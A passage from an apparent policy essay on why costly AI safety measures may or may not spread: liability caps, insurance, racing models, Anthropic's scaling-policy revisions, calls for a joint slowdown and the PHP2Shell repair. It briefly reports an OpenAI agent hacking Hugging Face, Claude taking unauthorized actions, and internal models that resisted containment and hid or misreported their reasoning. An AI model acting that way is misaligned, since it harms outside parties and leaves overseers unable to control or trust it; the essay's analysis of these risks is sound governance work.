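The states have also begun to include harm to strangers, citing an incident in July in which one of OpenAI's agents hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI says it has been reviewing its models' misbehaviour and has found nothing else close to that incident. Hugging Face could at least find out who had attacked it, which many victims of AI misuse could not do. If a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose model it was.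 Luckie and colleagues describe the same obstacle for forged packets, which are very difficult to trace to the network that let them out.

### When the harm is more than the company can pay

Even if victims can trace the harm, they cannot collect more than the company has. Suppose a disaster would do harm H, and the company is worth W. If the disaster has probability p and the courts hold the company fully liable, the most it can expect to pay is

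p × min(H, W)

where min(H, W) is whichever amount is smaller. For harms below W, liability gives the company the right incentive, at least in principle. Above W the company's loss stops growing, as in the case of the trillion-dollar developer.

The limit also weakens the company's reason to make a disaster smaller. An emergency shutdown system might reduce the damage from $20 trillion to $10 trillion without making the disaster any less likely. If the disaster happened, the system would save the world $10 trillion but save a $1 trillion company nothing, because the company would be bankrupt either way.

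Sometimes the law caps what a company must pay. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the nuclear industry's liability for a radiation accident. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) points out that the cap helps victims get money quickly but does nothing to limit the accident itself. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) says that California's SB 53 limits financial penalties to $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. For damage on that scale, the penalty would be less than 0.1% of the loss. *AI Insurance Is Expensive* (Levine, 2025) notes that if AI wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to sue.

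### Why cyber insurance did little for security

Insurance might solve part of this problem. An insurer can promise to pay more than a small developer could afford, and can charge careful developers less or refuse to cover reckless ones. Many people once hoped insurance would do the same for computer security, and in 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market for such insurance.

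The cyber insurance market grew, but *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that it did little to make computer systems safer. Insurers had poor data because firms kept many incidents quiet and attackers kept changing their methods. A wave of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and they responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums.

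Insurers also found it hard to tell which customers were careful. Most relied on long questionnaires, and a firm could truthfully say that it used two-factor login even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Insurers based premiums mainly on revenue and industry, so a firm that improved its security often paid no less. Some lawyers whom insurers provided after an attack discouraged investigators from recording what had gone wrong, in case the victim's opponents used it in court.

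Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to have at least as much trouble with AI as with cybersecurity. There is little data on past harm, the technology changes quickly, and experts disagree about which safeguards work best. A fault in one widely used model could also affect many customers at once. Cyber insurers responded to a similar danger by excluding some catastrophes from coverage, including certain attacks by states. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather regulators require incident reports and safety tests early than wait for insurers to produce the evidence.

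Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, is more hopeful. He writes that cyber insurers have recently begun scanning customers' systems continuously and now agree on requiring certain protections, including two-factor login. AI insurers could similarly pay experts to attack a model before covering it. Even a crude premium that rose with the scale of a developer's business would make the developer consider future damage sooner.

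Trout's best evidence is that nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report had estimated one in 20,000. This shows that insurers can sometimes price a rare disaster with very little data. But nuclear insurers could inspect the plants. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that AI insurers often cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist.

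Insurance could probably help most with harms that are large but still payable. According to Trout, insurers are already unwilling to sell OpenAI and Anthropic enough cover for their multibillion-dollar lawsuits. He wants developers to insure one another through a jointly owned company and, if they don't, he wants the government to require cover. Insuring one another could give developers a reason to inspect each other, but even together they could not pay for a $20 trillion catastrophe.

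### Whether the developer's own ruin is a deterrent

A developer might still be careful because a disaster would destroy it. This is most plausible for an accident that is visible and easy to trace. Trout compares such an accident to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, after which public opposition held back nuclear power for a generation. A similar reaction to an AI accident could cost a developer much more than the victims' claims. But the rest of the industry would suffer too, so each company might hope the others would pay to prevent such an accident.

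The very worst disasters could also kill the company's leaders, but that may not be enough to make them delay when the risk appears small. In the earlier example, a delay would cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and leave the company $2 billion worse off. A leader who owned 2% of the company would lose $40 million. They would delay purely to protect their own life only if avoiding a one-in-1,000 chance of death were worth more than that to them. People in dangerous jobs accept risks of about that size for far less, although a billionaire might well pay more.

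Fear of death has more effect when the delay nearly pays for itself. If the delay cut the risk by 0.25 percentage points, the company would be only $500 million worse off, and the same leader would lose $10 million to avoid a one-in-400 chance of death. Leaders who also considered the risk to their families, or to everyone else, would be even more willing to delay.

Fear for their own survival would lead AI developers to adopt a safety measure only if they believed in the danger and in their own power to reduce it. Delaying a model does little to protect them if a rival releases an equally dangerous one a month later.

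## What happens when rivals do not follow

An online shop that encrypted its connections gave its customers no reason to leave, because its goods and prices stayed the same. A rival gained almost nothing by skipping encryption. So K, the term in the adoption condition for the business a firm loses to rivals because of a measure, was close to zero.

Browser makers probably had more to lose if their rivals did not follow. If one browser had blocked unencrypted sites while they were still common, its users could have switched to another that opened them.

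Delaying a frontier model gives customers an immediate reason to leave if a rival's newer model can do more. It may also slow the developer's research, because developers now use their best models to help build the next ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this had made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer. A developer that waits a month may therefore start its next model late and with weaker tools than its rival. The loss of customers need not be permanent, since those who switch easily can also switch back, but a website owner deciding whether to encrypt did not face this risk.

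### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competing teams would cut safety to finish first. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

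A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

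s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n)

If the result is above 1, the team chooses complete safety. The table applies the paper's formulas with μ = 1.

| What each team knows | Enmity | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
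| Only its own capability | 0.5 | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 0.5 | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the risk rises with the number of teams, the enmity between them and, surprisingly, how much they know about each other's capabilities. When every team knows where the others stand, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70% chance of disaster. A leader that doesn't know how close its rivals are has less reason to cut safety that far. This result concerns knowledge of capabilities, so it is not an argument against letting outsiders check a developer's safeguards.

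The outcome also depends on μ, which determines how much skill counts compared with cutting corners. In the simplest version with an enmity of 1, two teams choose complete safety once μ reaches 2, and five teams do so once it reaches 5. Making safeguards faster and cheaper should have a similar effect, since a team gains little by dropping a safeguard that hardly slows it down, of which encryption is an extreme example.

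The percentages are not forecasts, because Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with one winner, whereas frontier developers release many models and share a market. A developer might also learn from a rival's accident before having one of its own. But the leader's dilemma is realistic, and Anthropic later described a very similar one in its own policy.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the company's original 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks "below acceptable levels". The company would therefore have to delay training or deployment until those safeguards were ready.

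METR's first post about responsible scaling policies, which Karnofsky quotes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue its own work in some scenarios if its rivals' work had become unacceptably dangerous. The developer would first have to try every other way of preventing the danger, including lobbying intensively for regulation. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

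Karnofsky says Anthropic's policy had always contained a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. But he accepts that Anthropic gave many people the impression that it had committed to pause even if others did not, and that the company is responsible for this.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to carry out the industry-wide measures alone.

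For models that could dramatically accelerate AI research, Anthropic's recommendation for all developers goes much further than its own plan. It recommends that any developer of such a model be able to argue strongly that even leading states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan includes completing ambitious security research projects, keeping central records of all critical development work and using AI to search those records for problems. These measures might eventually make theft very difficult, but Anthropic does not promise to wait until they do.

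A public roadmap with goals for security and other safeguards replaced the old deadlines. Anthropic promises to grade its progress openly but says the goals are not hard commitments. The new Risk Reports include a successor to the escape clause. If Anthropic believes the industry's overall risk is high, and goes ahead partly because rivals would create much of that risk anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and explain what it did to encourage regulation. Its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

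Anthropic kept some promises to delay, in an appendix about competitors. They apply only in certain circumstances.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Whether it will delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | To have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it has a significant lead |
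| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

A developer that makes the first promise is like the leader in the racing model, which can be careful only while it has a lead over its rivals. Under the second, a developer promises not to be the least careful when its rivals are careful. Neither promise covers the situation that worries people most, in which several companies are close together in the race and at least one is careless.

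The second promise also easily stops applying, because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If each of five competitors independently had an 80% chance of showing that it was careful, all five would do so only about 33% of the time. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a situation applies.

Anthropic has since revised the policy four times. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, has the same three promises. In April, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in other situations too. It describes this as mostly a clarification, and considering a pause is much weaker than promising one. Anthropic also twice revised its definition of the research threshold, which determines whether the first two promises apply.

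OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their safety commitments partly dependent on rivals' behavior before Anthropic's rewrite. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable ones. It would have to admit this publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than that developer. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI set a clearer limit on how far it could lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival, but Anthropic went further in its appendix by promising to tighten its safeguards when rivals are careful.

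### The argument over dropping the promise

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave competition as the reason. PC Gamer quotes him telling *TIME* that the company did not feel "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

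In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives broader reasons for not committing Anthropic to a pause without knowing the circumstances. He never regarded a voluntary pause as a core aim of these policies, and he doubts that one company's pause would persuade others to stop. Because of the grey zone, Anthropic might be unable to show that its models were dangerous, and people might think it was raising a false alarm. He does not rule out a future pause to alert people to the danger.

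He also thinks the promise was distorting Anthropic's judgement. If staff had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have had to stop or slow down, which would have greatly harmed the company and done little to benefit the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models were below the threshold or that the safeguards were on schedule, though he doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable decision.

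Karnofsky believes that achievable goals motivate people better. For example, he says he runs five kilometres faster when he tries to beat his own record than when he tries to beat the world record. He also argues that Anthropic was right to change the policy early, because if it had waited until a threshold forced it to stop, other companies would have learned that they could drop a safety promise as soon as it became inconvenient.

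*The Voluntary Brake*, a Substack article, takes the opposite view. It compares the developer to a pilot who is waiting to take off with an unresolved fault while a rival has just left the ground. The authority of the checklist protects the passengers, however sincere the pilot may be. The article argues that Anthropic's new policy gives more weight to flexible roadmaps and reports and less to a hard stop.

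This is a serious objection, because a promise to pause matters only when pausing would set the company back and rivals are still moving. Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected those conditions. Karnofsky's point about distorted judgement is probably his best reply, but it also supports another remedy. If employees find it hard to declare that a model has crossed a threshold when doing so would set the company back, the company could let outsiders decide. Few outsiders were ready to make that decision in February 2026, though METR's later work at Anthropic suggests that some could learn.

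The episode is evidence that measures requiring large sacrifices are unlikely to spread by example. Anthropic was among the developers most likely to keep such a promise, and it decided that it could not. But the test was incomplete. The company wrote that no rival had yet put it in the position it feared, so nobody found out how much a pause would have hurt it or whether others would have followed.

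### Whether rivals want to slow down

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every developer keeps going even though all of them would prefer to stop together. Karnofsky "strongly" thinks this is the wrong model for today's industry. The table shows how three kinds of developer might rank the possible outcomes, from first choice to fourth.

| Outcome | Reluctant racer | Willing racer | Developer that mainly fears a disaster |
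|---|---|---|---|
| It continues and its rival pauses | 1st | 1st | 2nd |
| Both pause | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Both continue | 3rd | 2nd | 3rd |
| It pauses and its rival continues | 4th | 4th | 4th |

Two reluctant racers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and get their third choice, when a joint pause would have given them their second. A willing racer also continues whatever its rival does, but it would turn down a joint pause, perhaps because it expects to win or does not believe in the danger.

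Karnofsky writes that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause by one of them "as an opportunity rather than a warning". By itself this doesn't rule out a prisoner's dilemma, since a company racing reluctantly would seize the same opportunity. But it is a prisoner's dilemma only if those companies would accept a pause that applied to everyone and that everyone could check, and his interview with 80,000 Hours suggests he thinks many would not.

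Voluntary adoption depends heavily on the answer. Developers that mainly fear a disaster need only reassurance. If each can see that the other has paused, neither wants to start again. A temporary push might be enough, as with internet protocols that have a tipping point.

Developers who race reluctantly need more than a good example, because each would gain by breaking an agreement to pause. They would need ways to check on one another and some penalty for cheating, and they might also need protection from antitrust claims. Developers who want to race would not sign, so only a law or a measure with no downside for them would change what they do. Even one such developer close to the frontier could make the others unwilling to pause.

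Some researchers reject the assumption that racing is in a developer's interest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the usual case for racing makes the situation look like a prisoner's dilemma. But it argues that racing raises the risks, that people may overestimate its rewards, and that it makes opponents more likely to race as well. If so, even a selfish developer might do better to hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It assumes a large prize for the winner and a catastrophe that would harm everyone, and finds that players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be.

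The two papers differ over what a developer achieves by waiting. Fear of a catastrophe is a reason to wait if the developer's restraint makes rivals more careful or lowers the total risk, but not if a rival takes its place and the danger stays the same. Frontier developers probably disagree about which of these would happen, so the industry may contain all three kinds in the table.

### Calls for a joint slowdown

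In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. It did not propose pausing alone, which in its view would only change who was in the lead. According to Quartz (2026), the company said a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who didn't think Anthropic's statement was "a genuine call to slow down". OpenAI had taken a different position the day before the statement, arguing in a report that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

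By September the companies' public positions seemed closer. Amodei proposed three steps. Developers would first give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, then coordinate on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

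*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's call for everyone to slow down. This is some evidence that their companies are reluctant racers, but praising a proposal commits them to very little. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei made the call. The leading company has the most to gain from a slowdown that preserves everyone's position, and Karpf doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself.

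By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had gone beyond statements and slowed or paused some training and releases, though neither was stopping development. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also reassigned teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous work.

### The reports of November 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Its sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in some tests, and that some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it. Some insiders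 thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more time for security. The sources are anonymous and may not represent most of the staff, but neither company disputed in its published reply that it might have to hold models back.

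The staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A developer that did this would lose sales, but it could still use the models to speed up its own research, so it might not fall behind. That makes it easier to withhold a model from customers than to stop using it. But as Anthropic said in its reply, "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A model that escapes control during internal research is dangerous even if no customer has used it.

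Six days later, Anthropic announced that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model internally to improve future AI, and that the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reported the delay.

How much the wait hinders research depends on how often new models appear. If Anthropic finished one every ten weeks, its researchers would be without the newest model for a fifth of the time, although they could still use the previous one. This is much less disruptive than a pause of months or years. Even so, Anthropic has accepted the delay in its research, where falling behind could matter most, without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

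The announcement accompanied a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and control the pace of frontier development. He presented Anthropic's steps as the start of following these principles voluntarily. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

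Amodei also explains how he thinks one company can get its rivals to follow. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In the passage, he doesn't name a practice that spread this way, and he is describing his own company's success. Interest from a rival's recruiters also doesn't mean the rival will slow its research.

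### Evidence that a costly measure can survive

The 14-day wait is a useful test because it is specific and could become harder to keep. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could check whether the company observes it, including when a rival has just released a better model. If Anthropic shortened the wait then, or made exceptions for urgent projects, this would suggest that the company keeps the measure only while doing so is easy. Lengthening the wait under the same pressure would be much better evidence that a burdensome measure can last.

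It would be even more impressive if other developers introduced a similar wait before any law required one. OpenAI or xAI could do so without an agreement, and outside evaluators could confirm when each company started using a new model for research. If the developers all introduced a wait only after signing a joint commitment, that would support the view that they are reluctant racers who needed assurance about one another. A developer that praised the idea but refused to adopt it even after every rival had done so would look much more like the companies Karnofsky has in mind.

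## Whether partial and slow adoption is enough

A practice can spread to most of an industry and still fail to protect the public. This matters little for HTTPS, because each site that encrypts its connections protects its own visitors whatever other sites do. With some frontier safety measures, most of the benefit depends on whether the remaining developers adopt them, or on how soon the last one does.

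### How a group's efforts add up

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Varian (2004) distinguishes three ways a group's safety can depend on its members, using the example of a city defended by a wall. If the wall's strength is the sum of everyone's work, safety depends on total effort. If attackers will climb over at the lowest point, it depends on the weakest link. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, it depends on the best shot.

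Suppose three builders contribute 2, 5 and 8 units of effort. The table shows how well the city is defended, and how that changes if the most or least diligent builder adds two units.

| Safety depends on | Efforts of 2, 5 and 8 | Best builder raises 8 to 10 | Worst builder raises 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Best shot | 8 | 10 | 8 |

One developer can invent a safeguard for everyone, so invention is close to a best-shot problem. Keeping weapons advice from a determined criminal is closer to a weakest-link problem, because the criminal needs only one model that provides it.

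Varian then works out how much effort each member would choose. If a member values a working system at v and each unit of effort x costs it c, its expected payoff is

P(F)·v − c·x

Here F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everyone's efforts, and P(F) is the probability that the system works. In the total-effort case, the member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort and the rest free-ride. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by doing more than the least willing member, so the member with the lowest ratio determines how safe everyone is.

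This limits the race to the top. When members of a weakest-link system act in turn, the first can set an example that the others will match, but only up to the level that the least willing member would choose for its own benefit. Any effort beyond that is wasted. Varian finds that a negligence rule can do better. Under this rule, a court sets a standard of care, and a member that falls short of it has to pay the others' losses if the system fails. The rule resembles Adler's proposal for minimum safety practices.

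### Nine adopters out of ten

If nine of ten equally popular websites use encryption, 90% of visitors have a secure connection, and the tenth site's lack of encryption does those visitors little harm.

Suppose each of ten frontier developers has a 5% chance per year of causing a catastrophe that harms everyone, unless it adopts a safeguard that eliminates this risk. If m developers have not adopted the safeguard and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year is 1 − 0.95^m.

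| Adopters out of ten | Website visitors with a secure connection | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40% |
| 5 | 50% | 23% |
| 9 | 90% | 5% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |

The first nine adopters remove about 35 of the 40 percentage points of annual risk, so partial adoption helps a great deal here. But everyone bears the remaining 5%, including people who deal only with the nine careful developers. If the tenth developer never adopts the safeguard, its risk accumulates to a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years, the same as the chance from all ten unprotected developers in one year.

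Nine adopters will achieve much less than this if the risks are linked. If all ten models would fail in exactly the same circumstances, the risk starts at 5% and stays there until the last developer adopts the safeguard. If the danger is a criminal who tries one model after another, nine filters only delay the criminal, provided the tenth model is capable enough. And if customers leave the nine adopters for the tenth developer, that developer will have more money to build a more dangerous model.

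### When a careful majority is enough

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin put the weakest-link objection to Karnofsky. A terrorist could look for the least protected model, or the most reckless company might have the most powerful one. Karnofsky accepted that much of this would hold if only Anthropic took precautions. But he hopes that precautions will spread to much of the industry, and he doubts that a careless minority would then determine what happens.

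Karnofsky argues that most societies have historically maintained a fairly good rule of law, even though criminals are free of many constraints that bind the police, because the law has far more resources on its side. He imagines a future in which the three most successful AI companies take moderate precautions, a second group takes fewer, and some developers take none. The leading companies' AIs would be running most of the economy and would help detect dangerous AIs and thwart their plans. He thinks a good outcome would be more likely than not in that future, though he stresses that it is not guaranteed and that these precautions could be far weaker than they should be.

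Partial adoption is enough only if the careless companies are behind. If they aren't, Karnofsky says, "then we do have a problem". The careful majority must also actively defend everyone else. A weapons filter on one developer's model doesn't affect a rival's, so 90% of developers could have filters while putting very few of their resources into defending the public.

The argument fits threats that need sustained resources and give defenders time to respond, such as fraud, most hacking, and an AI that must gather money and computing power before it can do much damage. It fits biological weapons poorly, because a small group might release a pathogen that spreads faster than defenders can respond. Karnofsky mentions them as a possible exception but points out that such an attack has so far been only theoretical, which is of limited reassurance if AI makes the attack easier than it has ever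 been.

Wiblin also suggested that recklessness could be an advantage. A country that feared falling behind might put AI in charge of military equipment before it thought this was safe, and buy the AI from a company with poor practices. Karnofsky agreed that his argument is weaker where recklessness helps.

Some people are more pessimistic about partial measures because they think safety has a threshold. On this view, associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, doing half of what is needed to control a superintelligent AI barely changes the chance of success. Karnofsky says he has tried and failed to understand the reasons for this view. If this view is right, even universal adoption of today's measures would not be enough.

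### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are some months behind the leading companies' models. A user who runs one privately can remove its safeguards or not install any. So if a dangerous ability comes with general progress, filters on the leading companies' models mostly delay the public's access to it.

That delay can still be valuable. Suppose open-weight models match the leaders' dangerous ability after L months, and society needs D months to prepare a defence against it. If D is less than L, the defence is ready before the open-weight models catch up. If L is 6 and D is 18, the public is exposed for a year, however good the filters are.

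Open-weight developers can lengthen the delay by testing for dangerous abilities before publication and withholding the models that have them. The success of this measure depends most on whether the most careless developer with a capable enough model takes part.

### The cost of waiting

Slow adoption can also leave the public unprotected, even if every firm eventually takes part. After the HTTPS standard was published, it took about two decades for HTTPS to cover nearly all page visits in Chrome. Visitors to unencrypted sites were at risk in the meantime, but the harm was limited enough for the web to keep growing.

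Suppose the same ten developers all adopt the safeguard, but one at a time, with the first doing so immediately. If a year passes between adoptions, the industry goes through 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 developer-years without the safeguard, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95^45, or about 90%. If only a month passes between adoptions, the industry goes through 3.75 unprotected developer-years, and the chance is about 17%.

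A constant risk of 5% a year is probably too simple, because the danger grows as models improve. It may therefore be better to measure a delay by how much models improve during it than by its length in months. If the whole industry were improving at the doubled pace that METR estimates for Anthropic, a 17-month lag like Meta's in publishing a safety framework would now cover as much progress as 34 months did at the earlier rate.

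Faster AI could also speed up protection. Karnofsky thinks AIs of roughly human ability could do far more alignment research in even a few months than people have ever done, perhaps millions of person-years. They might also find better ways to measure the risks or enforce agreements between developers. But this helps only if developers can trust the AIs enough to use their work, and choose to spend those months on safety.

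### The view that AI itself will spread slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to expect more time. They argue that a new AI method has little effect on society until people build useful products with it and organisations change how they work. They expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around production lines.

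They expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They examined about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about people, such as insurance and criminal justice, and found that most still relied on decades-old techniques. Safety is a major reason. A sepsis prediction tool made by the health software company Epic did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because each round of testing on real roads had to be safe.

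Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between trying AI and relying on it. A study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are more than two years old, so they are weak evidence of current use.

The evidence from 2026 suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger for hospitals than for AI companies. A frontier developer can use a new model in its own research as soon as it is ready, without waiting for customers to reorganise or a regulator to approve it. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the speed of progress in methods matters less because AI's risks come mainly from deployment, but internal research is also a form of deployment, and it has few of the speed limits they describe.

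Attackers face few of the limits that slow institutions' adoption of AI. A criminal whose AI-written attack fails nine times can try again, but a hospital that used a tool that failed as often would harm its patients. Organisations may also adopt defences as slowly as they adopt everything else. Slow adoption therefore gives society more time to adapt only if the danger depends on institutions adopting AI.

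### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A recent emergency in ordinary software security shows how much repair can achieve after prevention fails. About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released fixes for two critical flaws, called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take control of a server without logging in. In the first, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at a specific moment could leave behind incomplete data. PHP might later treat this data as valid and corrupt its own memory.

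Only the final stage of this repair took days, though people sometimes describe the whole repair that way. The dates below come mainly from The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) and from reports quoted in Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer finds the first signs of the memory problem, but nobody finds a practical way to attack it |
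| 11 August 2026 | The security firm Calif reports a working attack, and OpenAI independently reports the same underlying problem |
| 17 October | Someone tries the attack on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| 20 October | The flaws' identification numbers begin to circulate online |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes |
| 25 October | The security company Dream finds traces of a campaign that had taken over 25 servers, apparently with help from AI |

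The fix came ten weeks after the first working attack and about two years after the first warning. The PHP Foundation calls the delay a structural failure. Every possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing software, and the small security team, which worked by consensus, could not agree on one. Once Calif and OpenAI had shown how serious the problem was, fixing it became the top priority.

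The last stage went much better. The biggest hosting companies got the fixes before the public did, according to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*. DreamHost had updated its entire network by the day after the release. Exploitation attempts multiplied once the fixes were out, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. But most of what researchers reported still fits SC Media UK's late-October headline, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

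Luck also helped. Whittaker notes that the flaws were hard to exploit. According to an explanation Tsai quotes, an attack has to reach the same slot on the server again, which is difficult on a busy site because other visitors' requests keep changing the order.

Many servers remain exposed. *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619* (Cran, 2026) estimated that about three in four PHP services that disclose their version run 8.1 or older, for which PHP had released no fix. Services that disclose their version may be worse maintained than the rest, but even a much lower figure would leave many servers open to attack. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that by 19 November PHP had fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because an earlier PHP2Shell fix was incomplete.

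Finding the flaw was an example of Varian's best-shot case, because one good researcher was enough. Keeping it secret before the release was an example of his weakest-link case, because one leak could warn every attacker. Installing the fix fits none of his cases, because it mostly protected each site separately, as HTTPS does.

The foundation had scanned PHP with Anthropic's Mythos model earlier in the year, and it uses AI to check and group reports of flaws. But a person still makes every decision and works on every patch, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Between 1 July and the release, the team also had to work through more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. So AI can find flaws faster than a small team can deal with them.

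### Which AI failures allow a repair

PHP could recover because someone reported the flaw in time, engineers could write a fix, and most of the damage had not yet happened. Only some AI failures meet these conditions.

| Failure | Whether the developer can correct it | Whether anyone can undo the harm |
|---|---|---|
| A model on the developer's own servers gives dangerous medical advice | Usually, and for every user at once | Not for people it has already injured |
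| Someone finds a way past a weapons filter | Often, once the developer knows about it | Not if an attacker already has the instructions and uses them |
| An agent breaks into another company's computers | Yes, if the developer can still stop it | Largely, if the victim finds everything the agent changed |
| An open-weight model turns out to be dangerous | Only in later versions, because people keep their copies | Depends on what people do with it |
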